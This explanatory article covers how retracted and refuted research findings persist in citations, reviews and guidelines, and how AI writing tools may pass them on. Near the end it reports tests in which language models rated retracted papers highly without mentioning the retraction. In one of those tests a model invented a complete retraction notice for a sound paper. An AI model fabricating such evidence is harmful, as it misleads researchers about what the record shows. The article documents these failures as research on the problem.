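# AI writing tools and the persistence of discredited findings in scholarly literature

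## What makes a finding discredited, and where do AI tools enter?

A discredited finding is a published research result that readers should no longer rely on, either because a journal has retracted the paper as unreliable or because stronger later evidence contradicts it. Researchers were citing such findings long before software could write prose, and they still do. Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, many researchers have also used language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to continue or respond to text, to search, summarise and write. These tools may pass discredited findings on to new readers without mentioning the retraction or the contrary evidence. Papers written with them can also end up in the training data for new models, which may then repeat the same errors.

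### Notices, and what they leave out

Journals can amend a paper's record after publication in several ways. A correction fixes a fault that doesn't affect the main result, such as a mislabelled axis or a missing funding statement. An expression of concern warns readers of doubts that the editors have not resolved. An autism paper received one in October 2026, according to *Weekend reads* (2026), a digest from Retraction Watch, a news site that tracks retractions. A retraction is a formal notice that readers should no longer rely on a paper because of error, misconduct or another stated reason. For example, a journal retracted a biotech company's paper on Parkinson's disease for data manipulation (*Weekend reads*, 21 November 2026). Retracted papers usually stay online, labelled as retracted.

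Reinstatement reverses a retraction, for instance when a publisher finds that it issued the notice by mistake. Retraction Watch's *Elsevier retracts the least and reinstates the most, new analysis finds* reported that Elsevier reinstates papers at the highest rate among nine large publishers.

A failed replication, in which other researchers repeat a study and do not get its result, involves no notice. In 2011 the psychologist Daryl Bem published experiments that seemed to show people sensing future events. Stuart Ritchie, Richard Wiseman and Christopher French ran one of the experiments three more times and found no effect, but Bem's paper has not been retracted.

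Journals sometimes retract papers whose results are sound and leave false results unretracted. A journal may retract a paper because the researchers lacked ethics approval or had already published the same work elsewhere, neither of which makes the result false. The *Weekend reads* of 12 September 2026 listed a retracted PeerJ study whose researchers had secretly observed tourists' reactions to snakes. Watching people covertly may break ethical rules, but it does not make the recorded reactions wrong. Other retractions may involve paper mills, businesses that produce and sell fake or worthless papers. The journal Bioengineered retracted 119 papers in October 2026 during an investigation into suspected mill activity and other problems, according to Retraction Watch's *Bioengineered retracts 119 more papers as investigation continues* (2026). If a mill invented the data, the paper gives no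 reason to believe its claim, though the claim could still be true.

Unreliable papers that have not been retracted probably far outnumber retracted papers. *Retraction data are still useless* (2026), a blog post from the University of Regensburg, puts retractions at about 0.02–0.04% of all articles, and around 0.2% at recent yearly rates. It estimates that anywhere from 40% to over 80% of the unretracted literature is unreliable. That range is very wide, and "unreliable" covers much that nobody has shown to be false. But even if the true share were 4%, a tenth of the lower figure, unretracted unreliable papers would outnumber retractions at today's rate by about twenty to one.

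Whether a bad paper gets a retraction notice also depends on who published it. In *How Ten Publishers Retract Research*, Oppenlaender (2026) compared 46,087 retractions and found rates from 3.97 per 10,000 publications at Elsevier to 320.02 at Hindawi. He told Retraction Watch that the differences reflect editorial cultures and detection methods as well as misconduct. The absence of a retraction is therefore weak evidence that a paper is sound.

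### Where the notices are kept

The main list of retractions is the Retraction Watch Database, which the staff of the news site Retraction Watch built. Each entry gives the journal, the country, the dates and the stated reasons for the retraction. Crossref, a nonprofit that registers permanent identifiers (DOIs) for scholarly works, distributes the database as an open file. It also holds the update notices that publishers send it directly.

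A library guide from Hamburg University of Technology (TUHH, 2026) put the database at more than 63,000 retracted articles in February 2026 and noted that journals had retracted over 10,000 in 2023, a record. A personal data project, *Retractions Are Happening in Big Waves, Not One by One*, counted 68,658 records in the file. This count is probably higher because the file also covers corrections, expressions of concern and reinstatements. RetractBASE's *2025 Annual report* describes over 130,000 records of retracted or withdrawn publications since 2000, gathered from Crossref, PubMed, Google Scholar and other sources. These totals count different things, and a tool that checks papers against one list may miss notices that appear in another.

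The stated reasons for retractions also need careful interpretation. The publisher MDPI sorted the 2025 retractions by cause in a post on its own blog, *Learning from Retractions to Drive Prevention Strategies* (2026), and cautioned that mass retractions of paper-mill work can skew the breakdown for a whole year.

### How a tool comes to supply a reference

A language model can answer in two ways, and the difference matters a good deal for retracted work.

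One way AI tools can repeat a discredited finding is by answering from memory. Training adjusts a model's billions of numerical weights until it predicts well which fragment of text comes next in its training corpus, the body of text it learns from. When a user asks a question, the model generates its answer fragment by fragment from those weights, without looking anything up. It generates references the same way, as likely sequences of surnames, year, title and journal. The likely sequence is usually correct for a famous paper that the corpus mentions thousands of times, but for an obscure paper the model may attach a real author to a plausible title that nobody ever wrote. A retraction issued after training ends cannot affect what the model has learned. An earlier retraction may have had little effect, since the corpus can contain the paper itself and many articles that cite it approvingly,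 but only one short retraction notice.

The other way is retrieval. The software turns the question into a search query, fetches documents from a database or the web, and places passages from them in the model's input. The model then writes its answer using those passages, usually with links. Most references obtained this way exist. But for a retraction to reach the user, the database must have recorded it, the fetched passage must include it, and the model must mention it in the answer. A copy of the paper that someone posted on a personal web page before the retraction will not include it. Many chatbots combine the two methods, and the user cannot always tell which part of an answer came from a search.

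A researcher writing a paper with an AI tool might begin by asking for the important work on her topic, and the tool may include a retracted study in its list. She then uploads some of the papers for summary. The tool summarizes the file she provides, so if she downloaded a PDF before the retraction, the summary presents the findings confidently and without a warning. Next she asks for a paragraph of background with citations. The tool supplies both the claim and its reference, so she can use them without opening the source. Last, she pastes in a rough bibliography for formatting. If she asks the model to fill in missing volume numbers or DOIs, it may guess and add false details to a genuine reference.

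Researchers already use AI tools to work with the literature as well as to write. *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026) discloses using them to search for information, identify and summarise relevant literature, draft parts of the text and format references. *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (Kousha and Thelwall, 2025) reports a 2024 survey of 1,711 publishing academics in which support for literature reviews (12.5%) was about as common as the other leading uses, which were translation (13.5%), proofreading (13%) and drafting (12.5%).

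### How common AI assistance is

In one global survey, 58% of researchers used AI tools in their work in 2025, up from 37% in 2024, according to *Charting a Course for AI in Science* in Issues in Science and Technology. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, found that nearly half of the scientists surveyed use some form of AI every day. The sample was 637 researchers in the United States and Britain, according to Gamble's *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (2026). Respondents estimated that AI saved them just under seven hours a week, and also reported spending substantial time checking the tools' output. Surveys depend on what people remember and are willing to admit, and "using AI" can mean using a coding assistant or a protein model that plays no part in compiling references.

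Usage logs don't rely on scientists' memory. In *Science at the Frontier*, an OpenAI study, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 scientists and found that reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's scientific messages. These scientists had signed up for a ChatGPT plan for academics, so they were already interested in AI. Software sorted the messages, which protected privacy but ruled out a manual check, as 许 (2026) pointed out in *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI*, a Chinese news report on the study. The mix of uses also varies by product. *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* (2026) compares the ChatGPT figures with Google's for its Gemini model, where data analysis and modelling made up 42% of scientific interactions and research communication only 14%.

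A third approach is to examine the papers themselves. Language models use certain ordinary words unusually often, among them "delve", "underscore" and "pivotal", and the frequency of these marker words jumped after 2022. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) uses this jump to estimate the share of papers written with AI assistance. Let *q* be the share of papers that contain a given marker word and *p* the share that would contain it if nobody used a model. If every AI-assisted paper contained the word, the assisted share would be (*q* − *p*)/(1 − *p*). Some assisted papers do not contain it, so the true share must be at least that high. In December 2025 the word "these" appeared in 50% of biomedical abstracts, against an expected 33%, which gives 0.17/0.67, or at least 25%. The estimate is tighter when it uses a set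 of words so broad that nearly every assisted paper contains at least one. Applied to the full text of about 1.2 million open-access biomedical papers from 2017 to 2025, this method gave 77% for 2025 and 89% for that December.

The weak point is *p*, because nobody can observe how people would write today if language models did not exist. Holzwarth and colleagues extended the 2018–2022 trend in a straight line. Their estimate would be too high if authors have picked up the style from reading AI text, and too low if authors delete the telltale words. Saad and Ting (2026), in *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance*, dealt with this more openly by running their model under three assumptions about the missing baseline. Their figure for 2025 is 54%, with a statistical margin of 8 points either way and up to 26 points more depending on the assumption.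 It never fell below 36% in their checks.

Older and more cautious estimates are much lower. In *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing*, Gray (2025) treated the fastest yearly growth of each group of marker words before 2023 as normal and counted only the papers in excess of it. He estimated that these made up more than 10% of all papers published in 2024. His control words, colours such as "red" and "blue", showed almost no excess. Holzwarth and colleagues put the figure for full biomedical papers at 52% for the same year, so part of the gap between the older and newer estimates comes from differences in method.

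The definition of assistance matters even more. As Kousha and Thelwall acknowledge, marker words cannot distinguish text that a model generated from text that it only edited, or from a general drift in style. A researcher at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore used a detector to find whole passages of AI writing, and it flagged at least one in 12.4% of the 2025 biomedical papers he analysed, according to NTU's *How Much of the Scientific Literature Is Generated by AI?* (2026). Detectors make mistakes too, but a low figure for generated passages is compatible with a high one for any trace of AI. Neither figure measures how often a model chose a citation, and that share could be far smaller than 89%.

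Readers can seldom tell from a paper whether a model had any part in its references, because few authors disclose their use of AI. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in February 2026, examined 5,114 journals and 5.2 million papers. About 70% of the journals had an AI policy, and nearly all of these policies permitted AI use but required authors to declare it. Some explicitly allowed help with references and citations. AI-assisted text grew at the same pace in journals with and without a policy. Of the 75,172 papers published since 2023 whose full text He and Bu could search, 76 disclosed AI use, about one in a thousand. They did not know when each journal had adopted its policy, and some policies may have been too recent to show an effect, so the study is better evidence that authors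 don't disclose AI use than that the policies don't work.

### Three different faults

Discussions of AI and unreliable citations often mix up three faults, which call for different checks.

A retracted paper still exists, and anyone can look up its identifier in the Retraction Watch Database. Citing one can be proper, for example in a study of misconduct, provided the text mentions the retraction. The harm comes from unflagged citations, which omit the retraction.

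An author may cite a paper that does not exist, in which case a search for its title or identifier finds no matching work. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reported that an audit led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University found such references in about one of every 277 papers indexed in PubMed in early 2026.

An author may also repeat a refuted claim, citing a genuine, unretracted paper or no source at all. Checking the reference list won't reveal the error, so someone has to know the later evidence and compare it with the claim in the text. A search tool can return retracted papers even if it never invents a reference. If it screened out all of those papers, it could still repeat Bem's result as fact, because Bem's paper has not been retracted.

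## How often are retracted papers cited after retraction, and why?

In *Retracted, but still cited*, Thornhill (2026) matched the retractions in the Retraction Watch Database against the OpenCitations Index, an open record of which works cite which, and found 979,533 citations to retracted papers. Of these, 323,756 were made after the retraction, or 33.4% of the citations with a usable date. More than half of the post-retraction citations date from before 2023, so chatbots can have had almost no part in those.

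Citations after retraction are spread very unevenly over the 36,309 retracted papers that received any. The median is three per paper, but about 300 papers have more than a hundred each. Andrew Wakefield's 1998 article in *The Lancet*, which claimed a link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism, has 1,519. Mohasel Arjomandi (2026), in *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?*, counted about 62,700 retracted papers in the same database. The median falls to about one if all of them are included.

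*Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, a 2026 preprint, found a similar pattern in a random sample of 397 retracted papers from OpenAlex, a free catalogue of scholarly works. Of these papers, 53% had at least one citation from a year or more after retraction. The median paper had one such citation, and a single paper accounted for 637 of the 2,210 such citations.

Mohasel Arjomandi found that 103,349 biomedical papers published from 2000 to 2023, about 0.5% of the total, cited a paper that had been retracted in an earlier year.

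### What counts as "after"

The total depends heavily on where a study draws the line between before and after. Some researchers compare exact dates. Others have only years to work with, or leave a gap so as not to blame authors who had no chance to see the notice. Thornhill applied five such rules to the same data:

| A citation counts as post-retraction if | Citations | Share of dated citations |
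|---|---|---|
| its year is the retraction year or later | 436,223 | 45.0% |
| its date is after the retraction date | 323,756 | 33.4% |
| its year is after the retraction year | 272,082 | 28.1% |
| its date is more than 365 days after the retraction date | 207,410 | 21.4% |
| its year is more than one year after the retraction year | 180,885 | 18.7% |

One study can correctly report that nearly half of the citations to retracted papers come after the retraction, and another that fewer than a fifth do, if they use different rules for which citations count as post-retraction. The best rule depends on the study's purpose. An author whose paper came out two months after a retraction had probably finished writing before it, so a study of carelessness should allow for that delay. A study of what readers are exposed to should count the citation, because readers of the paper still meet the retracted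 finding without a warning.

The Retraction Watch Database covers more than retractions, and 2,471 of the identifiers in it belong to papers that no journal retracted. Thornhill found that including these papers would raise the count of post-retraction citations from 323,756 to 439,489, an increase of 35.7%. A 2020 paper in *Eurosurveillance* describing a laboratory test for COVID-19 would add the most, with 6,379 citations. The journal corrected the paper but did not retract it.

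Other details matter less for the total but can distort particular comparisons. OpenCitations lists 119 of the retracted papers under two or three identifiers each, so one citing work can appear in several rows. Counting every row gives Wakefield's article 2,941 post-retraction citations instead of 1,519. Newer releases of the index also contain more citations, mostly from recent years, and the post-retraction count rose by 20.9% over a year of releases. Someone comparing counts from different releases could mistake the increase for a change in authors' behavior.

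Few researchers fully report how they collected and filtered their data. Of the 27 earlier studies whose methods Thornhill could read, 14 reported when they had collected their citation data. Eleven used the Retraction Watch Database, but none of these reported whether they had filtered out its entries for papers that were never retracted.

Some counts deliberately go beyond retractions. Piccin (2026), in *The retraction ledger of a discredited science lab*, looked at 45 papers by Brian Wansink, a Cornell food researcher whose lab collapsed in a scandal over its data. Journals had retracted only 17 of them. The 45 papers received 739 citations after the first public sign of trouble, which could be a correction or a critical comment on a website. This figure is a reasonable measure of how long doubtful work stays in use, but it can't be compared with Thornhill's.

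### What citing authors tell their readers

In *Continued use of retracted papers*, Hsiao and Schneider (2022) measured how often biomedical authors mention the retraction when they cite a retracted paper. They searched about two million open-access articles for sentences citing any of the 7,813 papers that PubMed, the main index of the biomedical literature, listed as retracted as of August 2020. They found 13,252 such sentences in articles published after the calendar year of the retraction.

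To see which of these acknowledged the retraction, they searched each passage and the five sentences on either side of it for words beginning with "retract" or "withdr", and checked whether the article cited the retraction notice. They then read the matches by hand to exclude unrelated phrases such as "withdrawal symptoms". If an article mentioned the retraction at least once, they counted all its passages as acknowledging it. Even so, only 722 passages (5.4%) qualified.

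This method would miss an article whose only warning was a label in the reference list, so the true share may be somewhat higher. It is unlikely to be much higher, because most earlier studies of citations to ordinary retracted papers found similar figures. The articles all date from May 2019 or earlier, so the result is a fair record of how authors cited retracted papers without language models. Hsiao and Schneider also found that authors cited the papers in much the same parts of an article before and after retraction.

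In one well-studied case, the journal *Chest* published a clinical trial of omega-3 fatty acids in 2005 and retracted it in 2008 for falsified data. According to Lab Manager's *Study*, a news report on research by Jodi Schneider, other scientists were still citing the trial 11 years after its retraction, and citations had gone up since the notice. Hsiao and Schneider report that, in that research, five of 112 post-retraction citations mentioned the retraction.

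Citations of Wakefield's article documented its retraction far more often than citations in the omega-3 case, where 4.5% did. *The Lancet* retracted part of the article in 2004 and all of it in 2010, amid worldwide press coverage. *Assessment of Citations of the Retracted Article by Wakefield et al* (Suelzer, Deal and colleagues, 2019) examined 1,153 works that cite it and found that most did so critically. The share that documented the retraction rose from 38% for 2005–2010 to 72% for 2011–2018, so more than a quarter of the later works still omitted one of the best-known retractions in medicine.

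Hsiao and Schneider list studies of two notorious cases. In one, 47.5% of citations to two retracted COVID-19 papers mentioned the retraction. In the other, about a quarter of citations to retracted papers by the anaesthetist Scott Reuben did. Authors seem to mention retractions mainly when they have heard of them from the news or from colleagues, and most retractions never get such attention.

The high citation count of Wakefield's article is therefore a poor guide to how much people still believe it. Many of its 1,519 post-retraction citations come from authors describing a fraud. An obscure retracted trial with a hundred citations may mislead more readers, because almost none of those citations include a warning.

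### Why authors go on citing them

Authors seldom explain why they cited a retracted paper, so most of the evidence on causes is indirect.

The delay between writing and publication is the easiest cause to measure. An author may have finished the manuscript before the retraction and never rechecked the references. Hsiao and Schneider quote a median of 224 days from submission to publication in medical journals, with a maximum of 1,034. Thornhill's figures put a rough limit on how much this delay can explain. About 36% of post-retraction citations appeared within a year of the retraction. The median gap was 614 days, and a quarter of the citations came more than 1,541 days (over four years) later, too late to be explained by slow publication.

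Old files are another likely cause. Many researchers keep their own collections of PDFs, and a file downloaded before a retraction never changes. Reference managers, which store these files and format bibliographies, can in principle warn their users. Zotero, one of the most popular, has a tool for this, according to the University of Illinois News Bureau. But the warning depends on the data the program receives. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's *Black marks on published papers don’t change citation rates, new study finds* described bulk-downloading records of 47 retracted papers from Web of Science, a large citation index. Only the article-type field showed that they were retracted, and the alert in EndNote, another reference manager, did not go off. This one person's experience doesn't show how often such failures lead to a citation.

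Databases also label retractions inconsistently. Hsiao and Schneider cite a check of 150 retracted papers across six databases. PubMed labelled all 150, while EBSCO CINAHL, a database for nursing and allied health, labelled none. On the publishers' websites, 18 of the 150 PDFs carried no label, and about a quarter of the papers had no link to the retraction notice. OpenAlex, however, flagged 392 of the 397 papers in the random sample. Databases often cover milder notices less well. A researcher replying under the same Retraction Watch article wrote that Springer Nature and Thieme had posted many editor's notes on article pages that the indexes did not pick up.

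Better retraction labels would help only those who look at them. In *Post retraction citations in context*, Bar-Ilan and Halevi (2017) examined 238 documents that cited retracted articles from Elsevier's full-text database, ScienceDirect, where each article carried a clear retraction notice. The great majority of the citations were positive, including some to articles retracted for fabricated data. The citing authors had either not visited the article's page recently or not taken the notice seriously.

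Researchers sometimes copy a reference from another paper's bibliography without opening the source, so they would miss a retraction label on it. This may account for some post-retraction citations, but copying leaves little trace, so it is hard to estimate how many. Hsiao and Schneider's data are consistent with this explanation. After retraction, 79% of citing articles mentioned the retracted paper only once, compared with 70% before. About two-thirds of the single mentions that ignored the retraction were in introductions or discussions, where authors can mention earlier work in passing without having read it.

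A finding can also spread without a citation to its source. In the omega-3 case, researchers traced 161 articles that cited papers describing the retracted trial's methods or results. Of these, 23 relied on information from the trial without citing it directly. Checking their reference lists against a retraction database would not have caught this.

Some authors cite a paper knowing that it has been retracted, often for good reasons. Of the 722 passages that acknowledged a retraction, 453 presented the paper as part of the history of the topic and 62 used it as an example of problematic science. Systematic reviews, which gather all the studies on a question, most often cited a retracted paper to explain why it was excluded. Other authors defended the finding. One article mentioned the retraction of a study on predicting patients' response to a lung cancer drug, then added that later evidence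 supported the result. The text of the citing papers does not show how many authors knew of a retraction but did not mention it.

Other citing papers may be unreliable themselves, since paper mills pad their papers with references to one another. Mohasel Arjomandi cites a study of 416 paper-mill papers retracted in 2022, about 42% of which cited or were cited by at least one other retracted paper. He also followed 10.5 million biomedical papers that were unretracted in January 2024 until October 2026. Journals retracted 0.035% of those that cited no retracted paper and 0.27% of those that cited one. Among papers from the same journal and year, the odds of retraction were roughly three times as high for those that cited a retracted paper.

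That link is real but explains little of the total. Of the 218,561 papers in his data that cited retracted work, journals retracted 683 during the follow-up, or about 0.3%. Journals are slow to retract, so more retractions will follow, and some bad papers will never be caught. Still, most authors who cite retracted work are probably ordinary researchers who didn't check.

### How much a retraction reduces citations

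Authors cite a paper less after a journal retracts it. Citations to most papers decline with age anyway, so showing this requires a comparison group. Mohasel Arjomandi compared 11,788 papers retracted between 2000 and 2021 with unretracted papers from the same journals and years. The retracted papers had received about 1.3 times as many citations as the controls before retraction, but 0.66 times as many in the year after and 0.47 times as many in the second year. That is a drop of nearly two-thirds relative to the controls, though the retracted papers still received about two citations each in the second year. *A Multi-dimensional Investigation of the Effects of Publication Retraction on Scholarly Impact* (2016) describes a controlled study from 2013 that also found a faster decline for retracted papers.

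The more citations a paper had before its retraction, the more it lost afterwards. Memon, West and O'Connor (2025), in *Are Widely Known Findings Easier to Retract?*, matched 5,256 retracted papers to others from the same year, journal and field that had received exactly as many citations up to the retraction, then compared citations over the next five years. The trend was clear in absolute numbers but weaker in percentage terms, where some of the differences between neighbouring groups could be due to chance.

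Memon and colleagues had predicted this from a simple model of how news spreads. Each simulated scientist starts out unaware of a false finding, may hear it from a colleague and believe it, and may later hear that it was retracted. The model assumes that people pass on news of a retraction only to those who already know the finding, since it means nothing to anyone else. The correction therefore spreads easily when many people know the finding, but when few do, some believers never meet anyone who has heard about the retraction. The model leaves out a lot, since real scientists also read journals and databases, but it suggests why the omega-3 trial kept its uncritical citations while most of Wakefield's later citers mentioned the retraction.

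Not every study finds that retraction reduces citations. The Retraction Watch article on black marks reports a 2026 preprint by Hugo Studd, Alison Avenell, Andrew Grey and Mark Bolland, who followed 172 clinical-trial papers by one nutrition researcher. Journals had retracted 23 of the papers, attached an expression of concern or another notice to 79, and left 70 unmarked. Citations peaked 45 to 65 months after publication and then fell, in much the same way with or without a notice. The researchers saw little sign that any type of notice affected citations.

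The researchers believe the result holds generally because the trials appeared in 65 journals. Schneider told Retraction Watch that she was less convinced. Two facts support her doubts. Only 23 of the papers were retracted, too few to rule out a moderate effect, and the notices came an average of five years after publication, about when citations would have peaked anyway. The study may be better evidence about late and inconspicuous notices than about retraction in general.

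Simple before-and-after counts are even weaker evidence. *Citations of microRNA Biomarker Articles That Were Retracted*, a systematic review, found that 238 of 792 retracted articles, about 30%, had more citations after retraction than before. Retraction Watch's *top 10 most highly cited retracted papers* (2026) also includes such papers. But if a journal retracts a paper one year after publication and someone counts its citations nine years later, the paper has had nine times as long to collect citations after retraction as before. It could be cited much less often each year and still have more citations after retraction. These figures show that citations continue after retraction, but they can't show that retraction has no effect.

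### Retracted trials in reviews and guidelines

Post-retraction citations matter most where people act on the findings. Doctors rely on meta-analyses, which combine the results of several trials into one estimate, and committees use these to write guidelines. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025) traced retracted trials through meta-analyses and into guidelines in *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, published in *The BMJ* and known as the VITALITY study.

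Xu and colleagues began with 1,330 randomised trials in humans that journals had retracted by November 2024. They screened 82,398 citations to these trials in Google Scholar and Scopus, and found 847 systematic reviews that had included retracted trials in 4,095 meta-analyses. Sixty trained volunteers extracted the numbers. The researchers first tried to reproduce each published result, then recalculated it without the retracted trials. They reproduced 3,902 of the meta-analyses exactly.

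Removing the retracted trials changed the statistical significance of the result in 16.0% of cases, the direction of the effect in 8.4%, and the size of the effect by more than half in 15.7%. Meta-analyses of a few trials were the most vulnerable. In 205 meta-analyses, every trial had been retracted.

One example is a 2006 review that compared two drugs for nausea after surgery. Its analysis of 19 trials favoured granisetron over droperidol (relative risk 1.36, confidence interval 1.05 to 1.77). Only three trials remained after the retracted ones were removed, and they showed no clear difference (relative risk 0.94, confidence interval 0.67 to 1.33).

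Bad data may not explain all of the 16.0% of meta-analyses whose significance changed when retracted trials were removed. Removing any trial from a small meta-analysis can push the result across the threshold of significance, and Xu and colleagues did not remove sound trials for comparison. Their subgroups give some reason to suspect this effect, since significance changed in 15.7% of meta-analyses where the retraction involved problems with the data and in 16.0% where it did not. The percentages measure how much the results depended on the retracted trials, not how wrong the results were.

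Only 324 of the 847 reviews (38.3%) appeared after the earliest retraction among their trials. Those reviewers could have found the notice, though Bakker, Boughton and Faggion (2024) observe in *BMJ Evidence-Based Medicine* that reviewers often include retracted work unwittingly. The other reviews used trials that had not yet been retracted, so checking references at the time would not have helped, and someone would have had to correct the reviews later. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* reports that only 5% of reviews were corrected after a retraction.

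Xu and colleagues found 218 meta-analyses, in 68 reviews, where removing the retracted trials overturned the conclusion. That group includes meta-analyses left with no trials at all, so many of the 218 probably lost their evidence instead of reversing. Xu and colleagues then searched for guidelines that drew on the 68 reviews and found 157 documents, most of them from medical associations.

The 157 guidelines did not necessarily give bad advice, because a guideline can cite a review for one result when the retracted trials affected another. A 2014 guideline on nausea after surgery, for instance, drew on the 2006 review but did not use its comparison of droperidol and granisetron. On the other hand, the search covered only documents in English and missed guidelines that cited retracted trials directly. Xu and colleagues also write that a retracted trial contaminates about three reviews on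 average, but that average applies only to the 312 of the 1,330 trials that entered any meta-analysis.

### Paper-mill work in patents and policy

Suspect papers also reach people outside medicine. *Tracing high-profile attention to questionable research* (McIntosh, 2026) followed nearly 2,000 publications connected with the Pharmakon Neuroscience Network. *Paper mill studies get cited by clinical guidelines, policy docs and more* (Retraction Watch, 2026) explains that at least one author of each paper listed the network as an affiliation, but that it was a scheme for selling authorship, not a real group of scientists. An earlier case study, *Beyond Retractions* (2026), describes the network's authors as citing one another and thanking a funder that did not exist.

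McIntosh found that 57 of the publications had been cited in policy documents, 12 in clinical guidelines and 480 in patents. The patent figure, about a quarter of the papers, is the hardest to interpret because patents list earlier work to show what was already known, and a listing doesn't mean that the invention depends on it. The clinical guideline citations are more serious, though they involve less than 1% of the papers.

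McIntosh concludes that questionable research is as likely as other literature to shape policy and medical advice. The counts show that questionable papers do reach policy and medical advice, but testing whether they are as likely to do so would require a matching set of sound papers. Of 278 authors in the network whom McIntosh traced, over 90% kept publishing after it was exposed in 2022, and 23% were linked to a grant.

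Even if someone bought a place on a paper's author list, the data are not necessarily false. Journals have retracted only some of the network's papers, so a guideline committee that checked its references against the Retraction Watch Database would miss the rest.

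## Do language models know which papers have been retracted?

When a language model answers from memory, it rarely mentions that a journal has retracted the paper under discussion, even if the retraction made the news. The tests that show this used models from 2024 and 2025, several of them small, so they are better evidence of how answering from memory goes wrong than of how often the newest models omit retractions.

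### High marks for retracted papers

In *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025) chose papers whose retractions were likely to have appeared in a model's training data. They started with 56,705 papers from the Retraction Watch Database and Scopus, a citation index, and kept those that news sites, Wikipedia and social media had mentioned most. Journals had retracted most of the final 217. The others had a correction, an expression of concern or public criticism.

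In September 2024 the researchers asked GPT-4o mini (version gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18), a small OpenAI model, to grade each paper from its title and abstract on the four-star scale that Britain uses to assess university research. They made each request 30 times because the answers vary. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction, a correction or an ethical problem. About 73% of the papers averaged between three stars ("internationally excellent") and four ("world leading").

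The model's October 2023 training cutoff explains little, because only eight of the 217 papers first drew serious criticism after that date.

Twenty-seven papers averaged below 2.5 stars, and a trace of the retraction may have lowered some of these scores. The reports listed other reasons, such as weak methods or a lack of novelty, and for five papers they mentioned a controversial topic. Two further papers, included by mistake with a retraction notice in place of the abstract, averaged 1.01 and 1.13 stars. This suggests the model could use a retraction notice when its input contained one, although a notice might score low anyway because it describes no research.

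The prompt didn't ask about retractions. *ChatGPT Fails to Flag Retracted and Problematic Articles*, Khedkar's news report in The Scientist, cites Thelwall's explanation that a user wouldn't ask either. This makes the test realistic, but the test doesn't show whether the model lacked the information or had it and didn't mention it.

In a second test, Thelwall and colleagues took 61 claims from the retracted papers and asked the same model ten times whether each was true. They left out papers retracted only for duplicate publication or ethical violations, since those findings might still be valid. The answer was that the claim was true in 43.8% of cases, supported by research in 9.5% and partly true in 13.0%, about two-thirds in all. In 1.1% of cases, the answer was that the claim was false. Most of the remaining answers were that the claim was unproven, unsupported or uncertain.

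Some of the claims may well be true, because a retraction removes the support for a claim without disproving it. The researchers also had no matching set of claims from sound papers, so they can't tell from the two-thirds figure whether the model treats retracted claims differently from other plausible statements. At least one claim is certainly false, however. It concerned the earliest known species of cheetah, which was based on a single fossil that turned out to be a forgery. The journal retracted the paper in 2012, more than a decade before the test, but the model still affirmed the claim.

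The model's answers also changed from one attempt to the next. They described 38 of the 61 claims as true at least once, and five of those also as unproven or untrue at least once. They consistently cast doubt on five other claims, three of them about COVID-19 (ivermectin, face masks and vaccination). Thelwall and colleagues suggest that the model had either been trained on a great deal of text about these subjects or been given special safeguards for them.

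These results do not show what larger or later models do. Evidence on newer models is mostly anecdotal. McIntosh and Agrawal (2026), in *When Truth Pays the Disinformation Tax*, asked ChatGPT for trustworthy research on soy labels and taste. It recommended a paper by the food researcher Brian Wansink and described it as peer-reviewed, without mentioning that the journal had retracted it in April 2017. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) gives an example in which OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a small open model, confidently gave an answer based on invalidated science. Neither example shows how often this happens, and the ChatGPT answer may have come from a web search.

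### Asking about the retraction directly

In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) tested three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without an internet connection. He used the 161 papers from the earlier set that journals had retracted before October 2023. He gave each model a paper's title and abstract and asked it to say whether the journal had retracted the paper, explain why and copy out the notice.

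GPT OSS 120B, from OpenAI, recognised 29 of the 161 papers (18%). Google's Gemma 3 27B recognised 25 (16%), and DeepSeek R1 70B recognised 19 (12%). The training data for all three models extended to at least mid-2024, so the retractions were not too recent to be included.

The models recognised largely the same papers. All three identified the same 14, whereas independent guesses at the same rates would have produced an average overlap of about 0.5 papers. None of the models identified any of another 125. The models had evidently learned something about the 14 papers in training, but their explanations for the retractions were mostly vague or wrong. Gemma, for instance, attributed the retraction of a well-known superconductivity paper partly to fabricated data, but the journal's notice cited the origin of the materials, the measurements and the processing of the data.

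The prompt may have hidden some of what the models had learned. When they answered "no", they often explained that nothing in the title or abstract indicated a retraction. Thelwall takes this as a sign that they had searched the supplied text instead of drawing on their training. A different prompt might have produced a score above 18%.

To measure false alarms, he asked the models the same question about roughly 34,000 unretracted papers from eight MDPI journals. Given the full text, GPT OSS and Gemma together produced 55 false alarms, about 0.1% of the usable answers, and DeepSeek produced none. Nearly half of the replies didn't follow the required format or gave no answer. Given only the title and abstract, the three models produced 28 false alarms and 48,803 correct answers.

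Because retracted papers are rare, a model with these rates can wrongly flag more papers than it correctly identifies. Suppose a researcher screens 10,000 papers, of which 20 are retracted, roughly the share at recent yearly rates. A model that identifies 18% of retracted papers would find about four of them. At the false-alarm rate for titles and abstracts, it would also flag about six sound papers. The 18% comes from famous cases, so the model would probably find fewer than four retracted papers in an ordinary collection.

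When a model wrongly labelled a sound paper as retracted, it often made up the evidence. For one article in the journal *Fractal and Fractional*, a model produced a full retraction notice from a different journal. The notice listed three earlier works that the article had supposedly copied and ended with a signature line for the editor, but only the article's title was real. To check whether the models were reacting to mistakes in the papers, Thelwall asked them separately whether each paper contained "clear errors" of method. Gemma reported such errors in 97% to 100% of papers, depending on the journal, and GPT OSS in 58% to 95%. Because the models reported errors in most papers, those errors can't explain why they labelled only a handful as retracted.

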